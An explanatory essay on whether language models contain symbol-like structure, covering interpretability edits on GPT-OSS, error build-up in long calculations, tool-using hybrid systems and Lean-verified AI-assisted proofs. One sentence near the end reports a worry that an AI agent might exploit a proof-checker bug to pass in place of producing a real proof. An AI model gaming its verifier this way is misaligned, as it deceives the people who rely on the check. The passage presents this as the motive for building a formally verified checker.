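Four network designs, each trained on three list tasks, all gave good results, with the lowest average at 97.3 percent. By contrast, putting the letters in alphabetical order doesn't depend on their input order, and a formula without positions imitated networks trained on that task fairly well. Positional structure seems to develop when a task requires it, whatever the network's design.

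### Seven language models

McCoy and colleagues next tested seven language models with public weights: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer. The researchers chose to study the full stop, on the theory that it gathers information about the sentence before it, and trained a decoder to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector alone. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, even when it was given the formula's imitation of that vector instead.

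More surprisingly, for longer sentences with subordinate clauses and passives, roles based on word order imitated the vectors much better than roles based on grammatical position. The same was true when the decoder had to produce a diagram of the sentence's grammar instead of its words. The full stop apparently stores something closer to a numbered list of words than to the tree a linguist would draw. Such a list is a symbolic structure, but it offers little support for the idea that the network builds a grammar like Chomsky's.

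Because the decoder was new, the experiment could not show that the language models themselves use this structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore took one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and replaced its vectors for the part of the prompt that varied with the imitations, at all 25 layers, before it answered. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short computer programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. With roles suited to each task, such as "adjective modifying the object", accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on average.

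One rewriting task was to turn statements into questions when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary verb. Small networks trained on speech to children tended towards the wrong rule, but GPT-OSS was right more than 96 percent of the time.

### Moving an adjective inside the model

Changing a state and predicting the effect provides stronger evidence than imitating the state. Because the formula is a sum, it also specifies how to edit one part of a sentence. Moving "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" requires subtracting the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and adding its vector as an adjective of the subject. If GPT-OSS relies on this structure, it should then respond as if the input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

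McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the model's answer changed as predicted in 90.3 percent of cases on average. The table gives some of the results.

| Edit | Success (percent) |
|---|---|
| Change a number, so that −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4 | 98 |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 98 |
| Change which function a program calls | 95 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95 |
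| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 96 |

Editing the vectors at a word's own place in the prompt was nearly enough to replace it with another word. Moving a word also required editing the vectors of the words after it, so information about structure extends across the sentence.

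McCoy and colleagues tested whether these edits change a word's grammatical position or only shift its place in the word order, such as from fifth to eighth. They used pairs of edits that moved an adjective between the same two places in the word order but between different grammatical positions. If only order mattered, either edit would work on either sentence. Edits worked on their intended sentence at least 94 percent of the time. On the other sentence, the success rate was usually close to zero but rose as high as 61 percent when relative clauses were involved. GPT-OSS therefore represents grammatical position, though it seems to mix this with word order in some sentences.

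### Pairs the formula had not met

All these results could have a less interesting explanation. A network might have a long list of labels and no variables, with one code for "cats as subject", an unrelated code for "cats as object", and no shared part that means "cats".

To test this, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairs of words and positions while training the formula. For example, the training sentences might include "scientist" many times but never as the subject, and the formula would then have to approximate the vector for a sentence with "scientist" as the subject. It can succeed only if the network combines words and positions in a consistent way. If the codes for different pairs were unrelated, the best strategy would be to guess which leftover word goes in which empty position, and the chance of placing n words correctly would be 1/n!, or one in six for three words.

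The formula did much better than that on 11 of the 12 combinations of small network and task, on the middle layers of all seven language models, and on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. It failed on arithmetic. It also needed a penalty for using more dimensions than necessary. In preliminary tests on three of the language models, when all the pairs of interest were new, the formula got no sentences right without this penalty and 86 to 90 percent right with it. To check whether the method could succeed on networks that lack systematic structure, McCoy and colleagues tried it on networks whose codes they had designed. It extended to new pairs only when the design combined roles and fillers systematically.

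Although these pairs were new to the formula, the language models may well have encountered them in training. The test therefore does not show that the models can handle a word in a position where they have never encountered it, which Marcus had asked of networks in 1998. In a 2020 experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks that had encountered "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly codes only for the combinations it was trained on. In that case its representations would contain something like variables, but without the free generalization that made variables attractive.

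### From stored variables to operations

The symbolic theory needs operations over variables as well as roles and fillers. DISCOVER describes the states a network passes through, but McCoy and colleagues say they have not explained how the network produces or uses those states.

Other researchers have studied the operations that networks learn. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on programs that require it to follow a chain of variable assignments. For example, if a program sets a to 5, b to a, c to 3 and d to b, the transformer might have to give the value of d. The answer is 5, and the assignment to c is irrelevant. In the third phase of training, the transformer's accuracy rose sharply and no longer depended on the length of the chain, so it had apparently learned a general method for tracing variables.

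To find the network's method, the researchers ran each program a second time with a different number at the start of the chain, such as 7 instead of 5. They then copied parts of the network's internal state from the second run into the first. If copying a part changes the answer from 5 to 7, that part carries the variable's value at that moment. This comes close to the comparison of intermediate states that Marcus wanted, although a network trained only on programs could hardly avoid learning what variables do.

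Large language models are trained on much broader data, and researchers have found comparable mechanisms in them. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* describes how GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some components detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one. This circuit would work for other names too, which makes it look like an operation over variables. But small changes to the sentence's syntax can break it, whereas a rule about givers and receivers should still work after such changes.

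Researchers give a model a few words with their opposites and extract what they call a function vector from the resulting activity. When they insert that vector into an unrelated context, the model tends to produce the opposite of whatever word it receives. The operation seems to exist separately from the words it applies to, as in a symbolic program.

A 2025 paper by Smolensky and others added a theoretical counterpart, an algorithm over tensor product representations that would let a transformer learn a task from examples in its prompt. The paper shows that a transformer could work this way, but only experiments can establish whether trained ones do. In 2026 Xinting Huang and Michael Hahn introduced a way to search a network for regions that behave like variables without specifying the variables beforehand. Nobody yet knows whether those regions correspond to the roles that McCoy and colleagues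 found.

### Who did the parsing?

A formula that approximates a network's states may still misdescribe what the network does. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to studying the structure of a finished feather, not how it grows. They do not claim that any network multiplies fillers by roles. Several rival proposals for storing symbols in vectors are special cases of their formula, so its success cannot show which of them a network uses. The formula can also succeed with more detailed roles than the network has, because the extra detail does not worsen the fit.

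For GPT-OSS, the researchers wrote a conventional symbolic program for each task that assigned every token its role, so the program had already identified the subject noun before the formula was applied. Marcus objected that Seidenberg and Elman's network got its rule from an external teacher, and an eliminativist could raise the same objection here. But GPT-OSS itself read an ordinary prompt without the role labels, and edits based on those labels changed its answers as predicted. The labels therefore correspond to something in the model, but how the model works them out remains unexplained.

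### Text written by symbol users

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, by McCoy, Thomas Griffiths and three others, argues that networks combine ideas in humanlike ways only after training on material that symbolic systems produced, such as language, mathematics and computer code. Developers also use symbolic programs to check a model's reasoning during later training. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) observe that symbolic intermediate states have emerged in these models even though neither their architecture nor their training methods explicitly encourage internal symbols. The training text may encourage them instead.

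Griffiths and his co-authors use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts. They argue that symbolic systems belong at the computational level, for people as well as machines. They think the behaviour that psychologists once took as proof of symbols at the algorithmic level is no longer convincing evidence, because networks now behave in the same way. Anyone who argues for symbols at that level needs new kinds of evidence, or an account of how networks implement them.

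The 2026 experiments partly provide such an account, so McCoy's later paper gives symbols a role in the model's internal processing too. The structure came from the training text, but that does not make it less real, since children also learn language from people who already speak it.

However, the argument about training text is circular when applied to everyday English. Code and formal mathematics are undoubtedly symbolic, but saying that a symbolic system produced everyday English assumes what eliminativists deny. In their view, the people who wrote the text are networks without rules of grammar, so one network has learned from the output of many others. The list-reversing networks avoid this problem because nobody disputes that list reversal is a symbolic task, but for the same reason they provide little evidence about English.

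### Close to symbols, but not exact

McCoy and colleagues argue that their results favour limitivism over both of its rivals. They consider a 90.3 percent success rate too high for a network without symbols and too low for one that handles them exactly. They put more weight on an odd result from the full stops. The decoder reconstructed 71 percent of complex sentences from the vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96 percent from the formula's imitations of those vectors, even though it had trained only on the real ones. They attribute this to a slightly blurred symbolic structure in the real vectors, which the decoder learned to read and the formula restores to its exact form.

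Both arguments have gaps. An edit can fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles, so the missing 9.7 percent reflects faults in the formula as well as any inexactness in the model. The decoder could have improved because the formula leaves out other information that a full stop's vector presumably holds, such as the topic or tone, which helps the model predict what comes next. Without that information, the words could be easier to read even if the model stored their positions exactly.

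Limitivism is also underspecified, because McCoy and colleagues do not commit to a particular limit in which networks would become exactly symbolic. It could be unlimited training, unlimited size, perfect numerical precision or the absence of noise, and each leads to different predictions. If the relevant limit is size, symbolic structure should be more exact in larger models, which researchers could test by comparing models of different sizes.

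The inexactness may also be the most useful part. McCoy and colleagues think it probably lets networks combine systematic structure with the fuzzy, statistical side of language, though they allow that it might be noise. Both people and language models judge an argument's logic less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. We would expect this from a network in which structure and content interact, but a purely symbolic theory has to add something to explain it.

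### What the three views can still claim

Eliminativists have lost their strongest claim, at least for these models and tasks. Rumelhart and McClelland accepted from the start that rules approximately describe behaviour, but the new evidence is about causes inside the network. When researchers changed the network's internal states, a theory stated in roles and fillers correctly predicted the result nine times out of ten. In 2010 McClelland and others called symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading", which is hard to reconcile with that accuracy.

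Eliminative connectionists can still keep much of their position, however. Nobody built roles or fillers into these networks, so Marcus was wrong to think that only innate machinery could supply something like variables, even if networks need far more text than a child does to develop them. The networks were also tested only on tasks that a simple symbolic program could perform perfectly. None of the tasks required the past tense of an unfamiliar verb or involved the half-regular patterns behind "kept" and "slept", where the case for networks was always strongest.

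Implementational connectionists can point out that Marcus expected successful networks to contain variables, and that several now appear to. These networks don't implement variables exactly, but implementational connectionists might reasonably ask why exactness is necessary, since a computer with a faulty memory chip still runs its program, with occasional errors. *Whither symbols* notes that the field has no agreed account of when one system implements another. Until it has one, the boundary between a faulty implementation and a limitivist approximation will depend partly on how implementation is defined.

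The substantive question behind the definition is whether a network's departures from exact symbols contribute to its performance. Replacing the network's states with exact symbolic ones tests this by removing the departures. If performance gets worse, the network was using them, as limitivists expect; if it holds up, they were noise, and the network is an untidy implementation of a symbolic system. On the six GPT-OSS tasks performance held up almost completely, which favours the implementational reading more than McCoy and colleagues acknowledge. The same replacement would be a much better test in domains where structure is only partly systematic, such as everyday language, which they leave for future work.

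## Where learned systems still rely on explicit structure

The claim that networks can do without rules can mean that designers need not build rules into a system, that no rules operate inside it after training, or that it needs no external symbolic tools, such as a calculator, a programming language or a proof checker. A network could learn everything from examples and contain nothing like a rule, yet still need a calculator to multiply large numbers reliably. The experiments on GPT-OSS looked for symbols inside a network, so they bear on the second meaning. The case for tools concerns the third, and it depends on a difference between explicit procedures and learned skills.

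### A guarantee for every input

An explicit procedure can come with a proof that it works for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. For example, schoolchildren add long numbers column by column, starting from the right. Two digits and a carry of 1 add up to at most 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1. If the carry into a column is right, then the digit below that column and the carry into the next one are right too. Nothing carries into the first column, so every column comes out right, however long the numbers are.

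When a network learns addition from examples, the only evidence that it adds correctly is its performance on tests. If it adds 10,000 randomly chosen pairs of numbers without a mistake, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. The test is also weak evidence of how well it adds other kinds of pairs, such as longer numbers.

The guarantee covers the procedure but not the machine that runs it, and the procedure may still be wrong for the task. For example, a program that adds -ed to every verb will always produce "goed" as the past tense of "go".

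Small error rates matter most in long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple model in which each step succeeds independently with probability p and nothing corrects an error. The chance of t correct steps in a row is then pᵗ, which falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps. With 99.9 percent accuracy per step, the chance of 1,000 correct steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

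| Accuracy per step | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Steps until the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99.9 to 99.99 percent would hardly change the score on a short test, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. In real models, earlier errors can also lead to later ones. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. Models that answered directly then made more mistakes on later turns, while models trained to write out their reasoning first did not.

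### Long sums and long procedures

Language models that can solve advanced mathematical problems still make mistakes in long addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked six models, most of them from 2025, to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Every model became less accurate as the numbers grew longer, whereas the procedure taught in school works equally well for any number of digits. In most of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model either lined up the two numbers wrongly or made a carrying mistake next to a column that added up to 9 or 10, just below or at the point where a carry is due. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because it receives digits in groups of three.

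The carrying mistakes roughly fit the formula for independent errors. About a fifth of columns are close calls of this kind, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 of them. A model that got 2 percent of the close calls wrong would get about 74 percent of such sums right (0.98¹⁵).

Neural networks can make systematic errors in multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small models. When one model, Qwen3.5-2B, got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent by chance. Its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1 percent. The model seems to have tracked the rough size of the answer and whether some digits were odd or even, without reliably working out the digits. Models from other families did not show the odd-or-even pattern, so this may not be how networks generally multiply.

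Language models calculate much more reliably when they write out the intermediate steps. Without them, most models get over 90 percent of three-digit multiplications right, but *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that even the leading models cannot do five-digit ones. Sinha and colleagues found a similar contrast when models had to look up a series of numbers and add them all in a single answer. Even very large models could not reliably handle more than six numbers without written reasoning, but with it GPT-5 could handle 2,176 at 80 percent accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet could handle 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one every 10,000 steps.

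Written reasoning is a kind of explicit structure, although the network produces it. Internally, the network may represent a 7 as a slightly imprecise pattern of activity. Once it writes "7", the next step starts from an exact digit, so small errors are less likely to build up.

Even so, models have trouble following long instructions. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models a list of simple arithmetic steps to carry out in order. Average accuracy fell from 63 percent on 5-step lists to 20 percent on 95-step lists. Many answers skipped steps or never reached a result. Some of the models were small, but one with about a trillion weights also lost more than 55 percentage points. The team kept lists that led to divisions by zero or numerical instability, so length was not the only difficulty.

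*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests logic instead of arithmetic. Each problem consists of facts and rules in the programming language Prolog, such as "p is true of X and Y if q is true of Y and X, and s is true of X". The model has to decide whether a given statement follows. In half the cases it does not, because the researchers have changed one fact. GPT-5.5, the best of eight models, was right 67 percent of the time when the proof was 20 levels deep, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Several other models scored close to chance beyond 10 levels. A Prolog interpreter solves even the largest problems in half a second.

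Proofs twenty levels deep are hard because the rules branch and each proof needs every fact and rule in the problem. At 22 levels, those facts and rules ran to about 62,000 tokens. Most models could write at most 64,000 tokens in reply, which left little room to work through the whole problem. Stronger models and a higher token limit would probably raise the scores. But some of GPT-5.5's correct answers were also poorly supported. At the greatest depth, when it correctly answered that a statement did not follow, it identified the missing fact in only 34 of 84 cases.

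People would do far worse on these problems in their heads, and few can multiply two five-digit numbers without paper. Networks' failures at long calculations are therefore only weak evidence against eliminative connectionism as a theory of the mind. Ordinary speech doesn't require perfect accuracy either, since a speaker who gets one past tense in a thousand wrong still speaks good English. The failures matter more for engineers, who want machines to carry out procedures that people already do with pencil and paper or computers.

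### A million moves without an error

Engineers can also get reliable results from an unreliable network by putting a program around it. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, language models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number grew.

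Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reached over a million moves by asking the model for one move at a time. For each move, their program collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. It threw out answers with warning signs such as bad formatting, which often go with faulty reasoning. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same wrong choice otherwise, the vote picks the right move with probability

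pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, which gives only a 34 percent chance of solving the whole puzzle. A lead of four votes raises the chance to about 99 percent.

*LEAD* (2026) also found that models carry out long procedures more reliably when each step is separate, and that shorter input alone does not explain the improvement. In Meyerson's system, an ordinary program keeps the steps apart, passes the position of the disks from one step to the next, and counts the votes. The researchers also decided in advance what counted as a step. Even so, success is very likely but not guaranteed, because voting cannot help if the model's most likely answer is the wrong move. A short conventional program solves the puzzle exactly, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. Their method would be more useful for tasks that nobody knows how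 to program.

### Are today's best systems hybrids?

Marcus argues that the most successful AI systems now combine neural networks with symbolic programs, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* describes networks as good at learning but weak at generalization, and symbolic systems as the reverse. His favourite recent example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* points to a 3,167-line component in the agent's leaked source code that has 486 branch points and consists largely of if-then conditions. Marcus thinks this vindicates what he has argued since *The Algebraic Mind*. He also counts code execution as an example, since a model that calls code is "asking symbolic AI to do an important part of the work".

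The if-then conditions in Claude Code are weak evidence that its success depends on explicit rules. Nearly all large programs contain many such conditions, and their number does not show how much they contribute. To find out, someone would have to run the same model inside a much simpler program, or a weaker model inside the original program.

Code execution is a better example because Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without it. The model added long numbers far more accurately when it could run code. Python's addition is exact, but the model still made some errors when it did not use the tool or miscopied the result.

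Defenders of networks can reply that the model did the important work, since Gemini usually wrote a short Python script for the sum without being given one. Marcus originally argued that people need innate machinery for variables, whereas here the machinery is outside the network, which has learned to use it. This reply only partly helps eliminativists, though, because a network that writes correct programs probably represents something like variables itself, as GPT-OSS appears to.

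Some hybrids leave much less to the network. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a study by Timothy Duggan and colleagues in which robot-control models attempted the Tower of Hanoi. A system with a symbolic planner succeeded 95 percent of the time with three blocks, against 34 percent for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which it had not encountered before, it solved 78 percent of trials, while the neural models solved none. But its designers had built it for this kind of task. Marcus calls the hybrid approach "just a starting point" and admits that a general system would have to work out for itself what each task needs.

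Purpose-built planners are also clearly open to the criticism in "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that Scientific American discusses in its coverage of the dispute. Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat systems with built-in human expertise. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to a Python interpreter, which contains no expertise about any particular puzzle. But Sinha and colleagues point out that much reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a program, so even with tools, the model has to do some steps itself.

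Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students, provide another reply to Marcus. In 2024, AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, helped Google DeepMind reach silver-medal standard. A year later, as Keller and Eisenmann note, language models reached gold-medal standard. OpenAI and Google said that their models had written the proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI said that its model had used no tools. Mathematics at this level therefore doesn't require symbolic tools. However, Olympiad proofs are short enough for human experts to grade, so nobody needed a program to check them.

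### Seventeen million lines of proof

Much longer proofs need a different kind of check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Yates reported in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof while working with Claude. In a passage in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

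The proof is 17 million lines long. If each line independently had a one in ten million chance of containing an error, the whole proof would have about an 18 percent chance of being correct. No realistic track record for Claude would be enough to justify trusting a proof that long. But the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic.

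The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules of the proof passed, and that one of these checkers checked the complete proof in less than 28 minutes.

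A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent do so unless asked to. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false proof. That proof assumes standard set theory, but it means users no longer have to trust the checker just because it has worked so far.

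OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September was also fully formulated in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). In both cases a learned system found the proof and a symbolic one certified it. Lean had existed for more than a decade without producing either result, so the ideas did not come from the checker. But the checker may have helped the search, because rejecting a faulty step immediately lets the network try to repair it, so errors no longer accumulate as they do in the simple formula. The finished proofs do not show how much the networks depended on this feedback.

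The checkers also cannot verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to check this by reading the definitions.
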